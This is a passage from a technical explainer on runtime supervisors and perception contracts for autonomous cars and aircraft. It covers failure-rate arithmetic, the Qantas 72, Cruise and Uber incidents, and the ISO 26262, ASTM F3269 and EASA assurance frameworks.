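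The starting conditions are narrow. The lead car travels at 32 to 32.2 m/s, the following car at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the gap is between 79 and 100 m. The lead car brakes at about 2 m/s², much more gently than the 8 m/s² in the earlier example of following distance, and the claim covers only the next 5 s. A proof would cover every case within those limits. Engineers would need many such proofs or much wider sets of starting conditions to cover ordinary driving, and wider sets make the calculated ranges less precise.

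Some rules depend on the order of events, for example "the vehicle must pass the checkpoint before it enters the restricted area". Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, and software can automatically turn a formula into a monitor. The monitor for this rule needs only three states: not yet at the checkpoint, past the checkpoint, and rule broken. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) limits its method to rules whose violation always shows up within a finite time. "The vehicle arrives within an hour" qualifies, but "the vehicle eventually arrives" does not, because a vehicle that hasn't arrived yet might still do so.

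A monitor that waits for a rule violation may be too late to prevent it, so Abate and colleagues' supervisor simulates the main system's next commands, tracking the states of the machine and the monitor together. It accepts the commands only if they lead back to a region where a backup controller can obey the rule forever. Otherwise it carries out the last accepted sequence, as in Black-Box Simplex, and then the backup controller takes over permanently. Abate and colleagues prove that this prevents violations if the model is accurate and something correctly reports events such as "in the restricted area".

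One of He and Schumann's rules for NASA's taxiing system is that the aircraft must not be far to the right of the centreline and also pointing right for more than 10 s. The position and heading come from the network that the supervisor is checking, so if the network reports that the aircraft is on the centreline while it drifts towards the grass, the rule is still satisfied. The supervisor also reads GPS, though He and Schumann don't treat those readings as verified.

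Other rules check the brightness and sharpness of the image, whether dirt covers part of the lens, and the time of day. These checks don't use the network's estimates. The time rule allows operation from 9 am to 2:30 pm, but the 2:30 cutoff seems too late because performance dropped after 2 pm.

The supervisor can also switch between two networks, one that performs better overall and one that performs better when there is dirt in certain parts of the image. The switching rules come from simulator tests, which aren't strong enough evidence for He and Schumann's claim that the monitor assures the safety of whichever network it selects.

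### Combining a proof with a failure rate

A supervisor for a car on a public road will probably need both a proof for the short span from distance to braking and test results for the perception that supplies the distance. The combined evidence can be no stronger than the test results.

Suppose engineers prove that the car never hits a stationary pedestrian as long as perception places her within 0.5 m of her true position. The supervisor allows for the error by requiring a measured gap of 19.25 m at 15 m/s instead of 18.75 m. Suppose also that perception exceeds the 0.5 m limit once in 100,000 hours. The proof doesn't apply at those moments, so the most that engineers can conclude is

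collision rate ≤ rate of perception errors over 0.5 m + rate of all other failures in the trusted base

If the brakes and the supervisor's computer together fail once in 10 million hours, the bound is 1.01 in 100,000 hours. Making them perfect would lower it only to 1 in 100,000, which is still 10,000 times commercial aviation's rate of 1 in a billion.

The true collision rate could be much lower, because many perception errors happen when nobody is in danger. If only 1 in 100 errors led to a collision, the rate from perception errors would be one in 10 million hours. The proof doesn't establish this lower rate, so engineers would need separate evidence about how often errors coincide with danger. Errors may well be more common in dangerous situations. For example, darkness makes pedestrians harder to detect and also harder for a safety driver to see.

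The rate of one error in 100,000 hours needs evidence too. If errors occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

*e*^(−*λT*)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *λ*, the test has to be long enough that a system with exactly that rate would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting *e*^(−*λT*) to 0.05 gives

*T* = ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

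For *λ* = 1/100,000, that is about 300,000 hours without an error. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 125 days to drive that long, and at an average of 54 km/h they would cover 16 million km. If one error occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 474,000 hours, and with two it rises to about 630,000.

Perception also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true error rate is one error per million hours, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300,000 hours. For a 95% chance of an error-free test, the true rate has to be about one error per 5.8 million hours.

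The calculation relies on conditions that are hard to meet. The software can't change during the test, and the test has to match the conditions in which people will use the car. For NASA's network, 300,000 hours without an error at 9 am would be no evidence of how it performs at 3 pm. Someone also has to know the pedestrian's true position to within much less than 0.5 m, or the test will count undetected errors as successes. Measuring positions that accurately is practical on a surveyed test track, but much harder over 16 million km of public road.

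Engineers can lower the error rate they have to demonstrate by choosing a proof that tolerates larger errors. If the limit is 1 m instead of 0.5 m, perception errors exceed it less often, but the car needs an extra half metre of gap. The larger limit helps when perception places a pedestrian slightly wrong, but not when it misses the pedestrian completely.

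## Does dividing the pipeline into modules make it easier to verify?

Dividing the pipeline into modules makes verification easier, but mostly for the modules that were already the easiest to verify. For example, engineers can prove that a car stops in time if perception places a pedestrian within 0.5 m of her true position. They can do this only because perception is a separate module whose output they can describe. Some developers now train a single network to drive directly from sensor data, which removes that boundary.

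### Contracts between modules

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers write a contract for each module, which states what the module guarantees about its output if certain assumptions about its input hold. They then check that each guarantee is at least as strong as the next module's assumption. If every module meets its contract, the last guarantee holds for the whole pipeline, and engineers don't have to analyse all the modules at once.

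Suppose the car in the running example travels at up to 15 m/s towards a standing pedestrian. Three contracts are enough:

- **Perception** assumes daylight and a clean lens. It guarantees that every pedestrian in the lane is on the object list, with a position error under 1 m, and that the data is no older than 0.2 s.
- **The supervisor** assumes that this guarantee holds. It guarantees a full braking command as soon as the listed gap falls to 22.75 m.
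- **The brakes** assume a dry road and a full braking command. They guarantee a deceleration of at least 6 m/s².

To find the 22.75 m, engineers work backwards from the brakes. The car needs 18.75 m to stop. The pedestrian may be 1 m closer than listed, and the car may have travelled another 3 m since the sensors collected the data. The supervisor therefore adds 4 m. (A real one would also allow for the time between checks and the delay in the brakes.)

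Engineers can verify each contract with a different kind of evidence. The supervisor requires a page of algebra and the brakes require tests on a track, while perception requires a large amount of driving.

### Writing a contract for perception

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) started from the requirement that the car must stay in its lane and worked out which perception errors that requirement allows. This meant they did not have to define a lane in pixels.

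A perception contract gives, for each true position of the vehicle, the set of estimates that perception may produce. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) set two conditions in *Refining Perception Contracts*. The network's actual estimates must fall inside the set (conformance), and the vehicle must stay safe whichever of those estimates the controller receives (correctness). These conditions conflict because enlarging the set makes conformance easier but correctness harder. A 5 m error limit would be easier to meet than a 1 m limit, but the car would have to brake at 26.75 m.

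Hsieh and colleagues ran a lane-detection network in a simulator and fitted a formula to its typical estimate at each position. They then computed the largest set of estimates around the typical one that still kept the car in its lane. This makes the contract correct by construction, so they only had to measure how often the network conformed to it. Conformance was over 90% in some conditions but poor in parts of the car's range of positions.

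Li and colleagues applied the idea to an aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 km out. Their software removed combinations of ambient light and sun angle until it could prove the landing safe in the rest, provided that perception met the contract. In the remaining conditions, 92.4% of the sampled estimates met it. All 30 simulated landings in those conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions were unsafe. The search also found that glare from the sun at certain angles hid the runway markings from the network in almost normal daylight, a danger that engineers might not have guessed.

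The method is therefore a good way to decide when a system may operate, but 92.4% is far from a guarantee. A camera producing ten estimates a second would break the contract about three times every four seconds, and the proof doesn't cover those moments. The landings were probably safe anyway because one bad estimate can't move an aircraft far. Thirty safe landings show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 10 landings would fail. In a second case, a racing drone, the figure corresponding to 92.4% was 72.4%.

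The percentages also depend on where the samples came from, and Li and colleagues list changes in conditions after deployment as an unsolved problem. To address this, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes combining the proof with a separate validation step in the environment where the system will operate.

### Working out what perception has to get right

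Engineers can also start from the modules they understand and calculate what those modules need from perception. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, the camera network that guides an aircraft along a centreline. The aircraft had to stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction.

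The team first checked that the controller was safe with perfect perception. Their software then excluded every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, the least demanding requirement on perception that still guarantees safety.

This requirement allows many errors. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, but the network reports that it is left of the line and pointing right. The controller tells it to go straight, because an aircraft in that position would already be returning to the line. That is also the correct command for the aircraft's true position, so the error is harmless.

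Completing the proof would require showing that the network always meets the requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible and propose using the requirement as a runtime monitor instead. The requirement is small enough to serve as a monitor, with 7 states in its simplest version, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft.

One version of the monitor reads only the network's estimates and, in effect, works out the aircraft's true position from the known starting point and the commands since then. This is valid only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts, so a gust of wind could invalidate it. The team also used error rates measured on 11,108 images to calculate that the probability of the network breaking the requirement approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

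A contract doesn't show how dangerous it is when perception breaks it. Watson, Alur and colleagues estimated this danger for TaxiNet in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), using separate error models for bright and dark images. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. Over 40 time steps, from a start that was probably well aligned, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the line was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark.

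When the team pooled the images, they got a risk estimate of 30.7%, which is about ten times the risk in bright light and just over half the risk in the dark. A perception contract therefore has to state what lighting it assumes, and something on the vehicle has to check that the assumption holds.

### Using a contract while driving

A supervisor on the road has perception's estimate but not the true position, so it has to use the contract's error bound to work out where the true position could be. If the estimated gap is 25 m and the error is under 1 m, the true gap is between 24 and 26 m, and the supervisor acts as if it were 24 m.

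Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* on a simulated car that used camera-based neural networks to follow another car and stay in its lane. Another network turned each estimate into a set of possible true states, and the controller acted on the riskiest one.

The team ran 54 combinations of weather, road shape and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the camera networks, the car crashed or left its lane in 45, including every combination with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the corrected runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

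In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set. Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state, but in their test data it did so only 91.2% of the time. A trained network produces the set, so the safety claim now depends on a second learned component that nobody has verified. Still, the method is useful because it recovered 33 of 45 failures while adding little time and leaving the original networks unchanged.

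### The case against modules

Accuracy measured on one module can be a poor guide to the safety of the whole car. In the results from Miao and colleagues, nine of the 12 remaining failures occurred with the first steering controller, three with the second and none with the third, even though the perception networks and the correction were the same each time.

The pattern of errors matters too. Suppose two detectors each miss pedestrians in 1% of images. The first misses them at random, so at ten images a second, the chance of missing the same person for half a second (five images in a row) is 1 in 10 billion. The second misses the same 1 person in 100 in every image, perhaps because that person is wearing a dark coat. Only the second is likely to cause a collision. A contract that limits how long a miss may last can rule out the second detector and still allow the first, which a limit on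 average accuracy can't do.

Contracts can also discard useful information. The perception module may have measured a particular pedestrian's distance to within 10 cm using data only 0.05 s old. A supervisor that relies on the fixed contract still adds a 4 m margin, when 0.85 m would have been enough. In a longer chain, each module adds its worst-case margin, even though the worst cases rarely happen together. Engineers can reduce the excess margin by passing an error estimate with each object, but then someone has to show that the estimates are right.

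Some faults arise between modules that each pass their own tests. Suppose the perception team measures the age of the data from when an image reaches the computer, but the supervisor team assumes it is measured from when the camera takes the image. If the transfer takes 0.1 s, the data can be 0.3 s old. The supervisor brakes at a listed gap of 22.75 m, but the true gap may be only 17.25 m, in which case the car hits the pedestrian at 4.2 m/s (15 km/h). Assume-guarantee reasoning catches this fault only if both contracts define age in the same way.

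Finally, training modules separately may make the system drive worse. Training a perception module on its own might penalise a 1 m error behind the car as heavily as one directly ahead. If all the parts train together, training on driving mistakes can correct the perception errors that affect driving. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the industry's earlier collections of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. The post recommends fewer, larger models but gives no measurements comparing the two approaches.

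### What an end-to-end network leaves to inspect

The table compares what a supervisor can read in three kinds of main system.

| Main system | What the supervisor can read | What engineers can write a contract for |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Sensor data, object list, predicted paths, trajectory, commands | Each module |
| Jointly trained parts with structured outputs | Much the same, plus internal signals with no fixed meaning | Each structured output, but not everything that passes between the parts |
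| Fully end-to-end network | Sensor data, and either a trajectory or commands | Only the network as a whole |

A supervisor can still check the trajectory or commands from an end-to-end network, but it needs another source for the positions of obstacles. Certified control won't work either, because it requires the main system to supply evidence that justifies its actions, which the network can't do. A contract for the whole network has to relate pixels to steering, and current tools can prove such contracts only in narrow cases. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) makes these proofs easier by dividing up the image instead of the pipeline. Its method computes how each object in the scene changes the pixels and then combines the results, but its tests cover only simple benchmark tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

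Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a design between separate modules and a single network. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a model whose parts train together and exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model learns to use. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a structured form, which Waymo says helps it validate the driving while the car is on the road. A separate onboard layer then verifies the trajectories.

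A supervisor can check a trajectory against the structured outputs. But these outputs don't allow an assume-guarantee proof through the planner, because the trajectory generator also receives the embeddings. Even if every object on the list were correct, the trajectory could depend on something in the embeddings that isn't on the list. Any proof would therefore have to rely on the validation layer.

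In the August 2026 post, Waymo says this layer is independent and checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It also describes the layer as "AI-based" and says its techniques include reinforcement learning. This is quite different from a Simplex supervisor, which engineers keep simple so that they can verify it. Checking whether the tyres can supply enough grip doesn't require machine learning, but deciding which traffic rule applies at a junction might. Waymo doesn't specify which parts of the layer are learned.

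The layer may also not be fully independent of the model that generates the trajectories. According to the December post, that model also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, it could miss a pedestrian whom the model also missed. The two posts don't explain how much the layer uses the signals, whether it has its own perception, how often it rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection.

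Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles and, in the December post, less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is substantial evidence about the whole car's safety, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

The company uses that experience to argue against its competitors. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems can't meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. He gives no test results. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants also favour Waymo, because of its long head start.

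The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, but it quotes none of them and doesn't report what checks they apply to their networks' outputs. Software labelled end-to-end can still run with a separate safety system. NVIDIA, for example, also calls its main driving software end-to-end but runs its classical safety stack alongside it.

### Retraining one module

Developers often retrain driving networks, so a safety argument that still holds after retraining would save a lot of work. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a small change to a learned component can invalidate an analysis of the whole system. With contracts, engineers have to re-examine only the components that changed.

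Their software combines proofs, simulation tests and manufacturers' guarantees into one safety argument. In their main example, an emergency braking system measures the distance to the car ahead with radar, a laser and a camera network, and uses the middle of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within 1 m, the middle reading is too, however wrong the camera is. This is because the middle reading is either one of those two sensors' readings or lies between them.

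The manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and laser covered 35% of the simulated conditions, so the team spent all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, combining the guarantees with simulation showed that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when the team tested the system as a whole. The combined method exceeded 91.55% within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the figures were 99.81% for the combined method and 99.61% for whole-system testing.

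Both examples are simplified. The simulated sensors added errors to the true distance instead of using a real camera network, and the team assumed the manufacturers' guarantees held without testing them. The results show that contracts make better use of a fixed amount of testing, but all four figures are far below what a car would need on public roads.

If engineers retrained the camera network in the braking example, the argument for the 35% would still hold because it doesn't depend on the camera, but they would have to repeat the tests for the rest. In the drone example, the tests used the whole drone, so changing any module would mean repeating them.

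More generally, engineers can replace a module without redoing the rest of the argument under four conditions:

- The new module guarantees at least as much as the old one and assumes no more about its input.
- Engineers have new evidence that it meets its contract, since tests of the old network don't count.
- The contract covers everything that the rest of the safety argument relies on.
- The other modules stay the same. Joint training usually breaks this condition because it changes several parts at once.

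A perception network with an error under 0.8 m and data no older than 0.15 s could replace the one in the running example directly. A more accurate but slower network, with an error under 0.5 m and data up to 0.22 s old, would break the contract. The car would still be safe, because it would need only 3.8 m of the 4 m margin, but engineers would have to rewrite the contract and recheck the supervisor's proof.

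If a component keeps learning during operation, every intermediate version of it controls the machine. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) therefore requires the contract to hold throughout learning, so passing the tests before and after isn't enough.

Even when all the conditions hold, dividing the pipeline saves less work than it seems to. Engineers can keep the supervisor's short proof, but they have to gather the evidence for perception again, which took about 300,000 hours of error-free driving in the earlier example. A design such as Perception Simplex avoids more of this work. Its obstacle detector isn't learned, so developers can retrain the main system's perception without affecting the detector's guarantee.

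## What happens when the supervisor is wrong?

A supervisor can miss a hazard, intervene when the main system's action is safe, or start a fallback that makes things worse. It can also interfere with the main system, for instance when both send commands to the same brakes. Reducing one of these failures often makes another more likely.

### A missed hazard

Suppose the main system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the supervisor misses 1 in 1,000 of those mistakes. If the two failures are independent, an uncaught dangerous mistake happens once in 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million hours.

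Now suppose that 1% of the main system's mistakes have a cause that also defeats the supervisor, such as fog that blinds both sets of sensors. With a main-system failure rate *λ*, a shared fraction *s* and a miss probability *m* for all other mistakes, the combined rate is

*λ*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*) = (1/10,000) × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1 in 910,000 hours

This is about eleven times the independent rate. The table shows how often a dangerous mistake gets through for other values.

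| Mistakes that also defeat the supervisor | Supervisor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Supervisor misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 10 million hours | Once in 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | Once in 5 million hours | Once in 9.1 million hours |
| 1% | Once in 910,000 hours | Once in 990,000 hours |
| 10% | Once in 99,000 hours | Once in 100,000 hours |

With a shared fraction of 1%, halving that fraction reduces the rate by 45%, while making the supervisor ten times better at everything else reduces it by only 8%.

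The shared fraction, *s*, depends heavily on where the supervisor gets its data. Suppose half of the main system's dangerous mistakes are missed pedestrians. A command check that reads the same object list misses all of those, so *s* is at least 50%. The supervisor then at best halves the risk, to about one uncaught dangerous mistake every 20,000 hours. A separate perception channel can lower *s*, but not to zero if fog degrades both channels.

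The fraction of main-system failures that also defeat the supervisor, *s*, is hard to measure because main-system failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that *s* is below 1%, engineers need to observe about 300 main-system failures, none of which defeat the supervisor. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours of operation. Injecting faults in a simulator is much faster, but engineers can inject only the shared causes of failure they have thought of.

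### A needless intervention

A supervisor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe action in a million, it intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would experience this about once a month, and a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have 360 needless interventions a day.

In 10,000 hours, this supervisor intervenes needlessly about 360 times and justifiably once. If more than about 1 in 360 needless interventions caused a collision as bad as those the supervisor prevents, the car would be safer without it.

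One remedy is to intervene only after two rejections in a row. This delays intervention by 0.1 s, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m. A reflection that confuses a sensor will often still be there at the next check, so the two errors are not independent. If one false rejection in ten lasts until the next check, the car intervenes needlessly about once every 280 hours, compared with once every 28 million hours if the errors were independent.

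Qantas Flight 72 shows that a needless intervention can injure people. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 ft off Western Australia. Its flight control computers have envelope protection, which overrides the pilots if the aircraft is about to leave the range in which it can fly safely. One of the three units that supply air data began sending false spikes, some of which greatly overstated the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft wasn't stalling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured.

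The computers already checked for bad data by comparing the three units' readings. When one deviated, they used a stored value for 1.2 s. This handled a single spike, but not a second one that arrived just as the 1.2 s ended.

Envelope protection is a command check, and here it correctly applied its rules to a false angle of attack. The weakness was in the sensor check upstream, and Airbus redesigned how the computers process angle-of-attack data. The accident doesn't show that envelope protection does more harm than good. The investigators found only one such event in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and accident counts leave out the stalls that the protection prevented. The accident didn't involve machine learning, so a simple, conventional supervisor can fail in this way too.

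### An unsafe fallback

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, the taxi dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h).

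In its recall report to the US road safety regulator, Cruise traced the pullover manoeuvre to the software that detects collisions and selects the response. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact because it clears the lane.

The choice of fallback depends on perception. A mission supervisor that chooses between stopping and pulling over must determine what the car has hit and where that person or object is now, but outward-facing sensors may not detect what is under the car. A simpler rule, such as staying still after any collision with a person, needs less information, but the car still has to detect that it has hit a person.

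A stopped car on a motorway can cause another crash, so the Cruise accident doesn't show that staying put is always safer. It is also weak evidence about independent supervisors, because the collision detection was part of the company's own driving software.

Even a fallback that rarely fails can account for most of the total risk. Suppose the supervisor shares no failures with the main system, but its fallback causes a collision in 1% of the cases where it is needed. The combined rate is about 1 in 910,000 hours, the same as with a 1% shared cause.

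### Interference

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the driving system detected her 5.6 s before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system kept changing its classification and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

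Uber's system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 s before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because the engineers worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had braked at 6 m/s² as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 36 km/h.

The car, a Volvo XC90, also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a separate channel. Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving. The company told investigators that the two systems' radars might interfere because they used the same frequencies. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems.

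Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Uber then changed its test cars so that Volvo's system stayed on.

A separate channel is therefore useful only if engineers give it a protected route to the brakes and decide in advance which command has priority. A perception check might also have helped, because the object's classification kept changing, a sign of trouble that appeared several seconds before the crash.

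The simulations don't prove that Volvo's system would have saved Herzberg, and they came from the company that made it. A missing supervisor also wasn't the only problem. The car had a human operator who was supposed to brake, and the NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and oversight of its operators.

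### Splitting safety levels under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, assigns safety requirements an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. Requirements that need only ordinary quality management are labeled QM.

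Engineers can split a demanding requirement between two redundant parts, which the standard calls ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become:

- D for one part and QM for the other
- C for one and A for the other
- B for both.

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, and so on up to D as 4, the two parts add up to 4 in each case.

The first option suits a supervisor. Engineers develop the supervisor to ASIL D and the main system to QM, at least for that one requirement. But each part must meet the original requirement on its own, and the two must be sufficiently independent that no single cause defeats both and a failure in one doesn't spread to the other. To show this, engineers look for shared power supplies, memory, sensors, code and development tools, among other things. This analysis is mostly a structured argument and doesn't produce a measured value for the shared fraction *s*.

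A supervisor that takes pedestrian positions from the main system's object list doesn't meet the independence condition for perception errors, however carefully engineers develop it. It can still meet the condition for a narrower requirement, such as not exceeding a speed limit, if it measures speed independently.

Splitting a requirement doesn't relax the target for random hardware failures, which at ASIL D is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for the parts together. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A working detector that misses someone in a dark coat hasn't malfunctioned, so engineers have to address that problem under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

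### ASTM F3269-21

Aviation has a standard written specifically for runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21, comes from the standards body ASTM International. Its committee had uncrewed aircraft in mind, though the standard may also suit crewed ones. It divides the trusted part of the system into four components:

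- an input manager, which checks incoming data
- a safety monitor, which decides when to intervene
- a switch, which selects the output
- one or more recovery functions, which are the fallbacks.

Developers have to build all four components to the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, one of whom chaired the group that drafted the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* how this works. If a function is critical enough to need level A, the most demanding, the components that bound it need level A too, but the main system can have a lower level or none. This resembles the split between D and QM in ISO 26262.

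The standard distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and it treats the four failures differently.

| Failure | What designers have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | Make the monitor detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of a safe state | Required |
| Needless intervention | Choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate and write that rate into the specification | Recommended |
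| Unsafe fallback | Make the fallback keep the output within limits set in advance | Required |
| Interference | Have exactly one source of output at all times, without harmful jolts when it changes | Required |
| Interference | Prevent frequent switching back and forth | Recommended |

ASTM gives no figure for an acceptable false alarm rate. One number would hardly suit both a small drone and a passenger aircraft, but covering the whole subject with only a recommendation seems weak after Flight 72.

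The rule on coverage is stricter. Designers work out every condition in which at least one monitor can detect a problem, and every condition in which at least one fallback can deal with it. The aircraft may rely on the supervisor only where the two overlap:

permitted conditions = monitor coverage ∩ fallback coverage

Suppose a car's monitor works by day and at dusk but not at night, and its fallback can stop the car on dry and wet roads but not on ice. The car is then allowed to drive by day and at dusk on dry and wet roads. Pulling over with a person under the car would fall outside the fallback's coverage, provided that the designers had thought to consider that case.

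The input manager performs the hardest task, which is to turn untrusted data into data that the other components may use. It does this by checking the data's range, timing and consistency with other measurements. These checks work well for a compass heading, which can't exceed 360°, but are much weaker for an object list that leaves out a pedestrian. The Airbus computers also had a consistency check, and it failed on a pattern that its designers hadn't anticipated.

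The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so designers have to consider it separately. Many shared causes of failure arise there, for example when the supervisor and main system share a processor. The standard also advises against using a supervisor to make up for a badly designed main system.

### EASA's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for learned components that put more emphasis on evidence about the component itself. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out four levels of AI, from level 0, where software processes information without any link to a decision, to level 3, where it may act with little or no human intervention. Applicants would have to show that a learned system works safely within a declared range of conditions and provide evidence about its training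 data. The amount of evidence would depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system.

None of this is in force yet. EASA published its first proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its wider guidance, Proposed Issue 03, and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It also covers operations with no human present.

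For supervisors, the important question is whether independent checking can reduce the evidence that a learned component needs. EASA accepts that an AI tool used by an approved organisation in its work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. The conference paper doesn't extend this to software that flies the aircraft or mention runtime supervisors. It does raise the question of how operators will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment, and an observer could detect it.

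An unofficial blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports two details from the draft. In operations without a human, an independent "operational oversight system" would monitor in the human's place, which sounds close to what a supervisor does. An AI that makes operations safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be most catastrophic. Neither detail appears in EASA's announcement or its conference paper, so both are less certain than the rest.

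### Adding more supervisors

Since one supervisor can be wrong, designers might add another, but then they have to decide how many must agree before the car intervenes. For the table, we assume that each supervisor makes ten checks a second, misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous mistakes, and wrongly rejects one safe action in a million. For the "shared" column, we also assume that all the supervisors miss the same 1% of the main system's mistakes.

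| Rule for intervening | Mistakes missed, if independent | Mistakes missed, with 1% shared | Needless interventions, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | Every 28 hours |
| Either of two | 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | Every 14 hours |
| Both of two | 1 in 500 | 1.2% | Every 28 million hours |
| Any two of three | 1 in 330,000 | 1.0% | Every 9 million hours |

If either of two supervisors can intervene, but there is a 1% chance that both miss a mistake for the same reason, the car's miss rate falls only from 1.1% to 1.0%. Without that shared cause, it would fall by a factor of a thousand. Voting among three supervisors does more to prevent needless interventions, but shared causes would reduce that gain too. For example, a cloud of steam could make all three brake.

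A system with several supervisors also needs a way to choose a single response from their outputs. If each supervisor can approve an action or recommend braking, swerving or pulling over, two supervisors can produce 16 combinations of outputs and three can produce 64. ASTM requires an arbitrator to make this choice when a system has several monitors, and suggests that a designer could give priority to the fallback with the lowest risk. The arbitrator becomes part of the trusted base, and if it fails, the system can respond wrongly even when three working supervisors agree.

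Choosing the lowest-risk fallback is hard when supervisors detect different dangers. One might command a swerve left around a pedestrian while another has detected a cyclist on the left. Averaging their commands could steer the car into both. Nagarajan and colleagues say that arbitration between several monitors and fallbacks needs more research. Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by giving each supervisor a separate output to control, but braking and steering still affect each other through the tyres.

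Flight 72 had three redundant air-data units, and two of them worked correctly throughout, but the logic that combined the readings from all three let a false one through.
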